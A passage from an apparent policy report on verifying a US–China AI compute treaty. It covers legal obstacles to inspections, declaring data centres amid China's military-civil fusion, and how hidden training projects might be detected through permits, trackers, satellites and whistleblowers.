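The United States made a similar exception for nuclear inspections. The Additional Protocol gives the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) wider access to a country's nuclear sites and information. The American version, in force since 2009, excludes access to activities "with direct national security significance" and to places or information associated with them. The US government decides for itself what the exclusion covers. Germany and Japan accepted the protocol without such a clause.

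The comparison is a little unfair to the United States. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty allows it to have nuclear weapons, so it had no duty to accept these inspections. It first volunteered for inspection in the 1960s, partly to assure allies that their civilian nuclear industries would not be at a commercial disadvantage. China, which the treaty also allows to have nuclear weapons, had no Fourth Amendment or Senate to satisfy, yet it accepted a narrower protocol that mainly covers its nuclear dealings with countries without such weapons.

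An exclusion like the American one could seriously weaken an AI treaty. The IAEA looks mainly for undeclared weapons programmes in countries that have promised not to have any, so it loses little by staying out of American weapons laboratories. An AI treaty between the United States and China would be meant to restrain those two countries, and each might most want to check the computing used by the other's armed forces and intelligence agencies.

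### European rules

In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) would restrict what inspectors could do with personal data, such as staff records, users' chatbot conversations, or names in training data. It allows companies to process personal data when a law obliges them to, so a statute could authorise an inspection. Sending the data to another country or an international body requires further safeguards, or a special justification such as an important public interest.

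The nationality of inspectors could cause disputes. In 2025, Ireland's data protection regulator fined TikTok €530 million, mostly because staff in China had remote access to European users' data without adequate protection. If an inspectorate's Chinese staff could read such data from Beijing, it would also face the question of whether the data was adequately protected. Member states remain responsible for their national security, but the EU's Court of Justice held in 2020 that EU privacy law still applies when a government orders private telecoms companies to hand over data for security purposes.

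The same court struck down two arrangements for transferring personal data to the United States, in 2015 and 2020, after complaints by the Austrian activist Max Schrems. A case brought by one private citizen could thus end a treaty inspectorate's access to European data years after governments had agreed to provide it.

Trade secrets are less of an obstacle. The EU's 2016 trade secrets directive permits disclosures that European or national law requires, and the AI Act lets the European Commission request access to a general-purpose model, including its source code.

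European law can also give inspectors broad access. Under the 1957 treaty that created Euratom, the European nuclear energy community, inspectors have access at all times to places, data and people connected with civilian nuclear material. If an operator resists, the president of the Court of Justice rules within three days. These inspectors work for a community of friendly states and don't check material meant for defence, so we can infer little from the precedent about admitting a rival's inspectors. But it shows that a democracy can open private industry to fast, intrusive inspection when its legislators want to.

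### The American rejection of 2001

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans biological weapons but provides no inspectors. In 1995, its members began negotiating a protocol that would add declarations and visits. Pearson, Dando and Sims report in *Compounding the Error in Rejecting the Composite Protocol* that by July 2001, speakers for more than 50 of the roughly 55 negotiating states had backed the chairman's draft as the basis for a deal. The United States rejected the draft on July 25, and the Arms Control Association reported that the American delegation also declined to endorse further talks.

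Ambassador Donald Mahley explained the decision in a speech reproduced in International Information Programs' *U.S. Says Biological Weapons Protocol Would "Not Achieve its Objectives"* (2001). He mainly objected that the protocol would not catch violators. The United States alone had thousands of relevant facilities, perhaps tens of thousands, and inspectors would visit a random few from an almost random list. Because of where the world's biological work takes place, most visits would go to the countries least likely to be making weapons.

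Mahley also thought that visitors could infer trade secrets from ordinary sights. A plant's total capacity, for example, reveals how large a market its owner expects. He said that the United States had the most security information at risk because it had the largest declared biodefence programme. He also said that the draft broke conditions for ratification that American negotiators had repeatedly explained. Another delegation had dismissed commercial secrets as the concern of "only a few advanced countries" and wanted all mention of them removed from the text.

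Critics thought an imperfect protocol was better than none. According to International Information Programs (2001), former ambassador James Leonard had said at a House hearing two weeks earlier that completing it would improve American security despite its flaws. Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson told Chayes that the drug industry had exaggerated the danger to its secrets. He said research laboratories would have been exempt, and that a drug has commercial protection by the time it goes into production.

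The constitutional argument was probably the weakest of Mahley's objections, since Congress had already found a way to combine chemical inspections with warrants. He had a more serious objection in his doubts about whether the visits would achieve anything. He contrasted biology with chemistry, where a limited number of recognisable plants make the relevant materials and an undeclared plant is suspicious in itself. The largest AI data centres resemble chemical plants in this respect, but a cluster of 10,000 chips in an ordinary industrial building is closer to his biological case.

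Meselson's reply works less well for AI. Developers often do research and large training runs on the same chips, so exempting research could exempt the activity that the treaty limits. They also tend to keep their training methods secret rather than patent them, so no patent would protect a method that leaked. The trade secret objection is therefore stronger for AI laboratories than it was for drug companies.

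Mahley's complaint about which countries would receive the most visits may also apply to AI. The United States has far more AI computing power than China, so a treaty that allocated inspections by declared chips would send most of them to American sites. The burden would be real, but it would result from the American lead in AI, and an authoritarian state with the same lead would receive as many visits.

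Wasil and colleagues infer from the 2001 dispute and other cases that states will probably accept transparency in AI roughly in proportion to the danger they perceive. American policy on biological weapons has changed since 2001. In October 2025, the United States (2025) told a UN committee that it would lead an effort to strengthen the Biological Weapons Convention with modern tools. President Trump had said the month before that these tools would include an AI verification system.

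### Legal protection as a shield

The American rules on chemical inspections burden companies and taxpayers, but they also shield the country from scrutiny. In the earlier illustrative example, inspections with a 75% chance of success gave 90% detection in the open state and 80% in the closed one. If warrants and scope limits defeated a third of the otherwise successful inspections in the open state, inspections there would succeed 50% of the time and overall detection would fall to 80%, the same as in the closed state. If the president refused access altogether, only the 60% chance of a leak would remain, and the open state would be harder to check than the closed one. These figures are invented, but they show how legal protections could offset the greater exposure that comes with a free press.

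A closed government could reasonably say that it had opened its private sites by decree while its rival made inspectors go to court, and demand an exception of its own. Mahley admitted that the American conditions could in theory allow abuse, but believed that any abuse would be obvious to an objective observer. Chayes was less confident, and wrote that the early American record under the chemical convention, which included late reports and quarrels with inspectors, set an example that Russia and South Korea followed.

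Courts make a democracy's promises somewhat more credible. Once a treaty limit becomes domestic law, a company that breaks it risks prosecution, and its employees can refuse an illegal order knowing that a judge may back them. The effect is weaker for secret government projects, because the state secrets privilege lets the US government withhold evidence from lawsuits and sometimes get them dismissed. Courts are also unlikely to stop a president from leaving an agreement, as Trump left the Iran nuclear deal in 2018.

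The government of a closed state can get inspectors into a private data centre the same afternoon it decides to. But it may also control the staff, the logs and the electricity records, and can prepare all of them before the visit. China's secrecy and anti-espionage laws, for instance, could make it dangerous for an engineer to give an answer that officials had not approved. An American company may take a week to let inspectors in, but its managers, its customers and the local power company don't all answer to the government, so it would be harder to get them to tell the same false story.

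## Declaring compute where state, army and industry overlap

A government has to declare a data centre before inspectors can visit it, and a useful declaration includes more than an address. The other parties will want to know who owns the chips, who uses them and whether the site counts as military, because the answers determine which rules apply. In China, a provincial government may own a data centre, a state telecom company may run it, a private firm may rent the chips, and the army may be one of that firm's customers. Several answers could then be true at once, which could make the declaration hard for an honest official to complete and would let a dishonest one choose among them.

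### Military-civil fusion on paper and in practice

China's leaders have wanted civilian industry and the armed forces to help each other since at least 1978, when Deng Xiaoping encouraged arms makers to produce civilian goods. Hu Jintao introduced the term "military-civil fusion" in 2007, and Xi Jinping made it a national strategy in 2015. *The Staged Death of China's Military-Civil Fusion*, an essay in The Diplomat, traces the documents that followed. A 2015 defence white paper had a subsection on "deep" fusion, and the Five-Year Plan of March 2016 named the sea, space and cyberspace as priorities. In 2017, the Communist Party set up a central commission for fusion under Xi, and provincial commissions followed.

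After American officials began to cite military-civil fusion as a reason for visa bans and investment limits, the phrase largely disappeared from public use in China. Xi seems to have last used it in public in 2019, and it appears in neither the 2021 nor the 2026 plan outline. The essay argues that the policy survived. The party's charter still listed it after a revision in 2022, and Shandong's provincial commission was still operating in 2025. An appendix to Guangdong's 2021 plan mentioned a separate fusion plan that the province never published. In Qingdao, a laboratory that a civilian marine institute shares with the navy's submarine academy dropped "military-civil fusion" from its name but continued the same work, so an inspector who sorted sites by name would have missed it.

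Scholars disagree about how well China's military-civil fusion works. In *China's Military-Civil Fusion Strategy*, written for a US Air Force research institute, Stone and Wood describe a state-directed programme "far deeper and more complex" than American cooperation between government and business. *Myths and Realities of China's Military-Civil Fusion Strategy* (2021), from the Washington think tank CNAS, found it mostly aspirational. Few private companies worked on defence projects, and those that wanted to ran into licensing rules and red tape. Investment funds for fusion had announced about $68.5 billion, but some may have claimed more than they raised. The online defence magazine War on the Rocks reviewed a decade of reform and found a persistent divide between military and civilian organisations. In *New Five-Year Plan Could Boost PLA Combat Power*, Tang reads the 2026 plan as continuing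 the policy and takes the repetition as a sign that earlier reforms had limited effect.

American politicians have also said that Chinese law forces every company to share its technology with the army. CNAS called this a myth, since the government relies more on incentives than on coercion, but added that the party-state doesn't need a law to make a company hand something over. That caveat matters more for a treaty, because a company's civilian status today is poor evidence of how its chips will be used next month.

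Weak military-civil fusion would not necessarily make compute easier to declare. A well-run system would presumably keep a central record of which companies serve the army and with what equipment, while under a muddle of local schemes and half-finished reforms, there might be nobody who has all of this information.

### Who sells AI to the army, and who runs the chips

The best public evidence comes from the purchase notices of China's People's Liberation Army (PLA). McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on China’s Military-Civil Fusion*, collected 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts from 2023 and 2024. They found 1,560 different winners and looked closely at the 338 that had won at least twice. Of these, 243 were companies that reported no state ownership. State-owned enterprises won larger contracts, averaging about $747,000, compared with about $170,000 for the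 companies that reported no state ownership.

These numbers count organisations with some defence business, but they don't measure how many chips are used for army work. The notices leave out classified purchases, and many of the contracts are for things like drone simulators. The disclosed values total $535.5 million over two years, a tiny fraction of Chinese military spending.

The study also shows that an ownership entry can reveal little about a company's connections. iFlytek Digital won 20 contracts, more than any other company without declared state ties. It had been a subsidiary of iFlytek, a speech recognition company that worked on state surveillance in Xinjiang and Tibet, until iFlytek reportedly sold its shares in 2021. The ultimate beneficiaries of the new ownership were iFlytek executives, yet iFlytek Digital might be correct to enter "none" if a treaty form asked for its parent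 company.

The army also appears to want the same hardware as everyone else. *China's Military AI Wish List*, a Georgetown University CSET study of PLA requests, found that the army was seeking advanced American-designed chips and using language models trained on American chips.

Much of the computing that companies rent in China belongs to the state. The central government controls China Telecom, China Mobile and China Unicom, which run data centres as well as phone networks. China Telecom and China Mobile each reported more than 100 billion yuan (about $14 billion) in cloud revenue for 2024. Both are publicly listed, so outsiders can read their accounts, but these don't show who rented which chips. The Pentagon lists all three as Chinese military companies, a label that covers contributors to military-civil fusion as well as arms makers.

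The government also wants to link the country's data centres. In 2022, it approved a scheme to send computing work from the crowded coast to inland provinces with cheaper power. The 2026 plan goes further with a National Unified Computing Power Network. This would pool compute through state-backed scheduling platforms, according to DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), a collection of expert comments from Stanford University. If that works, a customer's job might run in Guizhou one day and Gansu the next. The platform's logs could then be the only good record of who used what, and they would be very useful to a verifier who could trust them.

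Beijing might not be able to trust its own figures either. During the anti-smog campaign that began in 2013, local governments in Hebei and Shandong under-reported emissions and disabled air monitors to protect their factories, until central inspectors bypassed them. A provincial government proud of its AI company could hide chips from both Beijing and foreigners. It could also exaggerate its computing capacity, because local officials like to announce big computing projects. Chinese media reported in 2025 that many of the new centres were largely idle. China could therefore send the treaty secretariat a false declaration without anyone in the central government deciding to cheat.

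### Distinguishability and integration

The political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe compare technologies on two dimensions. Distinguishability is how easily outsiders can tell military uses from civilian ones. It depends on what the technology looks like, how people develop it, where they deploy it and how quickly they can convert it. Integration is how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use it. Inspectors need more access when military and civilian uses look alike, but access is riskier for the host when the technology is widely used, because a visit to check one thing exposes many others.

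| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell apart | Long-range missiles in the 1970s: treaty limits, with satellites as the check | Warships in the 1920s: treaty limits, with each navy's own intelligence as the check |
| Hard to tell apart | Nuclear material: treaty limits, with inspectors in civilian plants | Satellites and spacecraft since 1970: failed talks on anti-satellite weapons |

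The 1978 and 1979 talks on anti-satellite weapons closely resemble the AI case. Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked to put the American Space Shuttle on the list of banned weapons, because a craft that can meet a satellite to repair it can also wreck it. The Americans replied that the shuttle was civilian and would never attack anything. They may have been sincere, but they struggled to find a way to prove it that was acceptable to them.

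Like satellites, AI data centres have military and civilian uses that are hard to tell apart and highly integrated. Military and civilian models run on the same chips in the same racks, and engineers train them by the same methods. Switching from one use to the other takes minutes, because it only requires loading a different program. The only strong clue is where and how a data centre is deployed, since a fenced compound on an army base with no outside network connection probably does not serve the public. The same building may also hold a hospital's records, a bank's fraud detector and a navy's sonar analysis. For these reasons, Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to be beyond the reach of arms control, and suggest that states regulate behaviour instead.

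That view is probably too gloomy about compute. If a treaty capped every large training run, military or civilian, inspectors would need to measure a run's size but not its purpose. Telling military and civilian computing apart would matter mainly if the treaty set different rules for them. The historical evidence is also thin, because only five cases in the survey of weapons technologies are both widely used and hard to tell apart from civilian versions, and the survey left out components such as microprocessors. Harack and colleagues assume that armies and spy agencies will use AI for secret work and that a treaty may have to cover even that. They still think rules for data centres could become verifiable after about five years of serious effort, though this depends on hardware that nobody has yet installed at scale.

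States can also make military and civilian uses of a technology easier to tell apart. Talks on a missile freeze failed in 1964, when Soviet space rockets and nuclear missiles shared boosters and launch sites. The United States wanted to inspect both, and Moscow refused. By the early 1970s, missiles sat in hardened silos while space rockets still stood on open pads, and Washington stopped asking for inspections. Governments could separate military chips from commercial ones in the same way, and Harack and colleagues recommend keeping AI infrastructure away from sensitive sites where possible. Military-civil fusion works against this separation because its purpose is to get the army and the economy to share technology.

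### Filling in the form for one data centre

A hypothetical data centre in Guizhou has 20,000 H100-class chips. A provincial investment company owns the building and the chips. A private AI firm rents 14,000 of the chips and uses 4,000 of those to analyse satellite images under an air force contract. A state telecom company runs the site and sells time on the remaining 6,000 chips through the national scheduling platform. The treaty bans training runs above 10^26 operations, the hypothetical cap used earlier, and requires each party to declare every site with more than 1,000 chips.

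A single computing centre can have both military and civilian ties. The Chinese military's National University of Defense Technology built the Tianhe-1A supercomputer for a centre in Tianjin that served oil companies and animators. The United States restricted exports to that centre in 2015 because it believed the machines supported work on nuclear explosives.

An honest declaration of the Guizhou site would include:

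- the location, the power supply, and the type and serial number of every chip
- the investment company as owner, with the provincial government behind it
- the telecom company as operator, with its power to reassign chips, and the AI firm's rights under its lease
- 10,000 chips on the firm's commercial work, 4,000 on defence work and 6,000 in the public pool, with the largest jobs on each
- fast network links to other sites, since a developer might split one training run between them.

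Most of these entries could be shortened in ways that are true but misleading. The province could name the investment company but not the government. It could describe the tenant as a private firm without mentioning the air force. It could report average use over a quarter, which would hide a month when the firm borrowed the whole pool. A treaty therefore has to define ownership and use precisely enough that misleading answers like these count as false.

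Every government would also want an exemption for its armed forces, and its wording could matter more than the cap. The table shows how long the exempt chips would take to complete one forbidden run, assuming the AI firm rents another 46,000 chips elsewhere and can link all its sites without losing efficiency.

| What the treaty exempts | Exempt chips | Time for one forbidden run |
|---|---|---|
| Chips while they do defence work | 4,000 | About 2 years |
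| Any site that hosts defence work | 20,000 | 145 days |
| Any organisation with a defence contract | 60,000 | 48 days |

Exempting every organisation that does military work would leave the rule covering very little. At least 1,560 organisations won AI-related work from the PLA in two years, and any company left out could bid for a small contract to qualify. Exempting sites is nearly as bad, because a government could shield a whole data centre by moving one military job into it. Exempting only the defence work would weaken the rule least, but inspectors couldn't confirm the figure of 4,000 without looking at what the air force was doing. They would have to trust the province's figure, which could grow.

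Nuclear inspections have a narrow exemption of this kind. A country without nuclear weapons may withdraw material from inspection for a permitted military use, such as a submarine reactor. It must keep the IAEA informed of the material's total quantity and composition, but need not reveal classified details of its use. Inspections resume when the material returns to civilian work. No country had used the exemption by 2025, although Brazil and Australia had begun talks about doing so.

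For AI, a government could similarly declare how many chips were exempt without revealing what they were used for. But reactor fuel stays in a submarine for years, while a chip can switch between exempt and ordinary work many times a day. A trained model is also harder to contain. If the air force trained a powerful model on exempt chips, someone could carry the weights to a commercial company on a drive, giving the company a model it was forbidden to train itself.

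### Asking questions under Chinese secrecy law

An outsider might test the Guizhou declaration by interviewing a technician, reading the lease, looking up the firm's shareholders and asking the power company for the electricity bills. Chinese law can make it dangerous for anyone to help with any of these.

China's Counter-Espionage Law, revised in 2023, covers documents and data "related to national security and interests" even when they are not state secrets, and it does not define those interests. The State Secrets Law extends to economic and scientific matters. A revision in force since May 2024 added duties to protect "work secrets", meaning official information that is not a state secret but could do harm if leaked. The 2021 Data Security Law bars anyone from giving data stored in China to a foreign court or law enforcement agency without official approval.

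People often can't know in advance what they may say. Xue Feng, an American geologist, helped his employer buy a commercial database on Chinese oil wells. The authorities classified the data after the sale, and in 2010 a Beijing court sentenced him to eight years in prison. In March 2023, police raided the Beijing office of Mintz Group, an American firm that does background checks on companies, and detained five Chinese employees. Some Chinese business databases cut back foreign access that year. Analysts use such databases to trace who owns companies like iFlytek Digital.

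A treaty could solve part of this. The Data Security Law allows for data requests under international agreements, and China could give inspectors immunity and pass a law permitting companies to answer their questions. That would protect the inspectors, but the technician in Guizhou could still face retaliation after they left. If he confirmed the official figures, the inspectors would learn little, because he would probably do so even if the figures were false. Outside researchers, who have no immunity, would still be at risk when they checked sites the government had not declared.

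American secrecy law would also hinder inspectors. An engineer in Virginia who told a foreign inspector about a classified cluster could go to prison under the Espionage Act. But commercial leases, shareholder lists and electricity bills there are rarely secret, and an official would struggle to make one secret after somebody had sold it.

### The United States under the same test

The US government would also have trouble with the form. In August 2025, it agreed to take a stake of about 10% in Intel for $8.9 billion. Over a third of the money came from a programme to make secure chips for the military. The government took no seat on the board, but it now part-owns a company whose products a treaty might count.

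The same companies also serve both military and civilian users. In July 2025, the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Since 2022, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle have shared a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $9 billion. A treaty that exempted every organisation with a defence contract would therefore exempt most leading American AI companies, which have far more compute than the 60,000 chips in the Guizhou example.

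Details of some classified American computers are public. El Capitan, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, does secret nuclear weapons work, yet the laboratory has published its speed and its number of processors (about 44,000). Other cases are less clear. In October 2025, the US Air Force offered land on five bases to companies that wanted to build AI data centres. Such a data centre would be privately owned and might serve ordinary customers, but it would be on a military base.

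A month later, Amazon announced plans to add nearly 1.3 gigawatts of computing for government customers across its top secret, secret and less restricted regions. At the 1.4 kilowatts per chip assumed earlier, a tenth of that could power about 90,000 chips, enough to finish the forbidden run in a month. If the treaty exempted classified sites, the United States would have at least as much room to cheat as China.

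A 2023 executive order required companies to tell the US government about training runs above 10^26 operations and about very large computing clusters, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The order showed that American companies could make such declarations, though they reported only to their own government.

American companies can also refuse the military in public. In February 2026, Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on using its models for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic sued. The Pentagon's response was coercive, and another company might have given in quietly. But anyone who read the news learned that the military was using Anthropic's models and what the two sides disagreed about.

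### Fusion or the missing checks

Chinese experts regard the United States as the country with the most military-civil fusion, according to CNAS, and some Chinese reforms copy American agencies. If overlap between army and industry were what made a declaration untrustworthy, the American declaration should be among the least trustworthy.

If China abandoned military-civil fusion and moved all its military computing onto bases, its commercial declaration would become simpler, and inspectors could visit the Guizhou site without coming near the air force's work. But outsiders would still have few independent ways to check whether the list was complete, and a forbidden cluster could sit on one of the bases. If instead fusion continued, but Chinese reporters could investigate it, courts published the lawsuits and auditors answered to an elected legislature, the entries would still be messy. Outsiders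 could then use the press, court and audit records to identify many of the false entries, as they could for a commercial data centre in Virginia.

The lack of outside checks therefore seems a greater obstacle to believing a declaration than military-civil fusion is. Fusion makes a full declaration harder to get, since even an honest government will hesitate to open a building where its air force is a customer. It also gives a government more excuses to claim an exemption. Outside checks have limits in both countries. Cleared members of Congress and government auditors can look into classified American programmes, but a rival state has no reason to treat their silence as evidence that a declaration is complete.

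Military-civil fusion has made the PLA's purchasing slightly easier to observe, because the PLA began to advertise more of its contracts to attract private suppliers. McFaul and colleagues could count 1,560 contract winners because the notices were public. The PLA could have placed the same orders with the old arms makers without announcing them. The Chinese government dropped the phrase "military-civil fusion" from its plans once foreigners started using it against Chinese companies, and it could take down the notices for the same reason.

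## How a hidden AI project would come to light in each kind of society

If a government leaves a data centre off its treaty declaration, the project may still come to light, because any large project involves outsiders, such as the clerk who stamps the building permit, the lender who asks for accounts, and the electrician who mentions the job to his brother. The earlier worked example used invented figures for the chance of background detection over a year, 60% in an open state and 20% in a closed one. Evidence on how outsiders find commercial data centres, and on who reports wrongdoing, gives some idea of whether such a gap is realistic.

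### Permits, power and company accounts

American data centres leave a long paper trail because builders need local permission. Most have backup diesel generators, which normally require an air quality permit. Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which explains how the research institute compiles its public database of AI data centres, says the permit applications often contain a lot of detail, such as blueprints, the owner's name and the number of buildings planned. The generators also indicate roughly how much power the site will use.

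Campaigners also uncover information. In 2025, the Southern Environmental Law Center published aerial photographs of 35 gas turbines at xAI's data centre in Memphis, although the company had applied for a permit for only 15. But information can be slow to come out, even in an open society. The city of The Dalles, Oregon, went to court to stop a newspaper from learning how much water Google's data centres used, and gave in after 13 months. In those 13 months, a cluster of 100,000 chips could have finished the hypothetical forbidden run a dozen times.

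Paperwork in China can also reveal details about a site. Epoch AI's database entry for a large site in Inner Mongolia, *Huawei Horinger*, used a local government notice to estimate when one building would start operating. Chinese citizens have been able to request official records since 2008, but officials may refuse if they think disclosure would endanger national security or social stability. State-owned companies run the electricity grid, so the people who know how much power each site draws work for the state.

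Company accounts show a clearer difference. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) estimates that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, occupies about a fifth of China's data centre capacity and rents nearly all of it. ByteDance is private and files no annual report with American regulators. Two of its possible landlords, GDS and VNET, do file because they are listed in the United States, but they won barely a third of the orders that ByteDance and Alibaba placed between 2024 and 2026. Outsiders who rely on published accounts would miss most of the rest.

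### Reporters and research papers

Data centres are hard to build quietly in the United States because they have become a political issue. Residents object, councils hold hearings, and reporters turn up. *The New York Times* first alerted Epoch AI to a group of Amazon sites in Mississippi. Chinese developers face little of this opposition, according to CBS News' *While many Americans resist, China embraces AI data center boom*. In November 2026, the network's reporters could still interview farmers in Inner Mongolia about the construction, but foreign correspondents can work in China only as long as the government allows it, and in 2020 the government expelled more than a dozen American correspondents.

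Information also leaks from Chinese companies. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* analyses a leaked transcript in which DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, described the company's computing infrastructure and training methods in unusual detail. But Liang was talking about a legal business, and the leaker probably risked less than someone exposing a secret state programme would.

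Published research is the one source from which outsiders may learn more about China than about the United States. DeepSeek reported that it trained its V3 model on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips, while the leading American laboratories now publish little about their training runs. A forbidden project would presumably publish nothing, but a halt in publication can itself be a clue. In 1942, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British physicists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and he wrote to Stalin that they must be working on a bomb. The same inference would be weaker for AI, because companies often stop publishing for commercial reasons.

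### What the public trackers can see

Public trackers appear to find about the same share of AI computing in China as in the United States, which suggests that openness does not make a large difference. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) compiled a dataset of large AI clusters from public reports, with Chinese speakers helping to collect the data, and compared it with outside estimates of how much computing existed. The dataset covered 10–20% of Chinese computing performance and a similar share of American.

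Comparing companies gives a different result. The estimates in this table are rough and cover Nvidia's H100 and closely related chips at the end of 2024.

| Company | Estimated chips | Share in the dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | 350,000 | 43% |
| Microsoft | 475,000–855,000 | 14–25% |
| Google | 170,000 | 5% |
| Amazon Web Services | 200,000 | 0% |
| Apple | 180,000 | 0% |
| ByteDance | 310,000 | 3% |
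| Tencent | 230,000 | 0% |

The dataset covers 16–20% of the five American companies' combined chips and about 1.5% of the two Chinese companies' chips. China's national figure must therefore come mostly from other owners, probably including the local computing centres that officials often announce. But Amazon and Apple are as absent from the dataset as Tencent, despite operating in an open society with strict disclosure rules for listed companies. Those rules require companies to report their spending but not the location of their chips.

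Chinese announcements are also harder to use because they often leave out the type and number of chips, or combine several sites into one total. According to The Next Web's *Inner Mongolia signs $27bn of AI computing projects*, local authorities put the AI capacity of the whole Horinger area, with its 62 computing centres, at 143,000 petaflops (a petaflop is a quadrillion calculations a second). Epoch AI's estimate for Huawei's site alone is about 160,000 petaflops if the chips store each number in 8 bits. At 16 bits the site's capacity would be roughly half that, so both figures could be right if the official one assumes 16 bits. An official total that doesn't specify the number format could be off by a factor of two.

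American policy has contributed to the secrecy. In the late 2010s and early 2020s, the United States often imposed sanctions after China announced a new supercomputer, and in 2022 China stopped submitting machines to the Top500, the public ranking of the world's fastest supercomputers. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* identifies the sanctions as the likely cause. Trackers also withhold some information. Epoch AI's *GPU Clusters*, the public version of the paper's dataset, anonymizes Chinese clusters and rounds their figures, but gives full entries for clusters elsewhere.

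A newer database, Epoch AI's *Data Centers*, seems to show a much wider gap. Most of the 99 sites it describes are American. Globaia's *The Build-out*, a visualisation of an earlier version, counted only three Chinese sites out of 86 and attributed this to what open sources can verify. On December 3, 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the database covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% confidence range of 30% to 79%.

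That is probably only part of the reason. The database began with 13 of the largest American data centres, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, and its compilers generally look for the biggest sites first. China has fewer sites of that size. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) reports that Horinger is among China's largest AI sites but has only 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Everlyn and colleagues, who work for a research firm that sells its data, have mapped more than 1,000 Chinese facilities of all kinds. So a team that reads Chinese and has paying customers can find a great deal, though published estimates of China's total capacity still differ by a factor of 15.

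Epoch AI does not publish separate coverage figures for the two countries, but its estimates for two Chinese sites give a rough idea of China's coverage. Horinger has about 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* describes a second Inner Mongolian site with computing power equal to about 160,000 of them. Huawei had sold roughly 907,000 by the end of March 2026, so the two sites would hold nearly 30% of the total. This figure is uncertain because analysts inferred the type of chip at both sites from national sales. If the true share is even half that, though, outsiders can see a fair amount of China's domestic AI computing.

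Outside analysts see Chinese data centres in less detail than American ones. For the Stargate data centre in Abilene, Texas, Epoch AI had six estimates of power capacity from different kinds of evidence, which put each building between 139 and 190 megawatts. For Horinger, analysts relied mostly on photographs of the cooling equipment, and their estimate of its computing power ranges from 36,000 to 141,000 H100 equivalents. At Ulanqab, they can count the buildings but label ByteDance's ownership of the chips "speculative". American companies often keep their rental deals secret too, so outsiders may not know who uses an American site either.

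All these figures describe sites that nobody was trying very hard to hide. Work at Horinger, for example, began after an official ceremony. A forbidden project would have no ceremony in either country, so the trackers probably overstate b in both, and their figures don't show in which country b would fall further if builders tried to hide a project.

### Satellites and spies

Satellites can photograph Inner Mongolia as easily as Texas, so a society's openness matters least for this kind of detection. *Chinese satellite company releases images of Nvidia, Apple HQs* (Zhang, 2026) reported that a firm under American sanctions had published pictures of both campuses and called them "routine satellite news". But analysts have to know roughly where to look. After the press named Madison County, Mississippi, Epoch AI's staff scanned images of the area, found freshly cleared land and matched the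 buildings there to an Amazon site in Indiana. The county covers about 1,900 square kilometres, or about 1/5,000 of China's area.

Even so, researchers have found things in China that its government did not want found. In 2018, they used construction tenders and satellite pictures to document internment camps in Xinjiang, and by 2020 journalists at BuzzFeed News had identified more than 260 fortified compounds. In 2021, a team in California found about 120 new missile silos near the city of Yumen. Both projects were huge and had distinctive shapes, yet the camps had been growing for about a year before the first good evidence appeared.

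Foreign intelligence is harder to compare because its successes stay secret. A spy can work more easily in an open society, where foreigners travel freely and engineers list their employers online. In 2024, American prosecutors charged a Google engineer, Linwei Ding, with stealing the company's AI secrets while secretly working for Chinese firms. China is much more dangerous for informants, and *The New York Times* reported that the Chinese government killed or imprisoned 18 to 20 CIA sources between 2010 and 2012. But an agency that can't learn much about a country from its newspapers has more reason to spend money spying on it, and American agencies have large budgets.

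It is unclear from outside whether the effort has worked for AI. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* expresses only the hope that the US government secretly keeps a credible estimate. Secret evidence is also less useful in a dispute. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists national intelligence among six main ways to verify a treaty, but warns that third parties would struggle to check it. If Washington accused Beijing of hiding a cluster and refused to say how it knew, other governments would have to decide whether to believe it. Newspaper leaks and publicly available permits avoid this problem, and open societies produce far more of both.

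A treaty can at least forbid interference with satellite monitoring. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, points out that US arms treaties with the Soviet Union and later Russia, from SALT I to New START, forbade each side to interfere with the other's remote monitoring.

### The people who talk

An engineer inside a secret AI project could tell inspectors more than any photograph. In *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, Beri and Baker (2026) studied 30 people who had exposed wrongdoing in 15 industries between 1978 and 2020. They chose the cases at random from two public lists, one on Wikipedia and one from the Government Accountability Project, a Washington group that supports whistleblowers, and recorded dozens of facts about each.

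At least 90% were insiders, mostly mid-level employees or executives. At least 87% seemed to have a moral motive, although many also had other motives. Their organisations retaliated against 57–67% of them, and 43–57% suffered career damage. (The ranges reflect cases with missing information.) Four people received death threats.

These findings come mainly from open societies, and 73% of the cases were American. The retaliation rate cannot be compared with a figure for China, because the lists contain people who became well known and whose reports had some effect. An engineer in a closed state who reports a secret laboratory and disappears never gets onto a Washington group's list, and neither does the colleague who saw what happened to him and kept quiet. Harsher repression could therefore leave fewer cases to study without changing the retaliation rate among them. Beri and Baker acknowledge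 the bias towards famous and successful cases, and suspect it also explains why only 13% of their whistleblowers stayed anonymous.

The order in which people complained is more useful for thinking about closed states. Half of the whistleblowers first went to someone inside their own organisation, but by their last report more than 80% had gone outside it. In an open state, they may be able to go to a regulator, a legislator, a court or a newspaper. An engineer on a secret government project in a closed state has none of these options. If he complains internally, he is complaining to the people who ordered the project, and to complain outside he may have to leave the country.

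Exposure may come too late in both kinds of society. In cases of continuing wrongdoing with a known end date, the wrongdoing typically lasted about three years. At least two thirds of the whistleblowers first reported it within a year of discovering it, but a training run that takes a month could finish before such a report.

### Protecting informants under a repressive government

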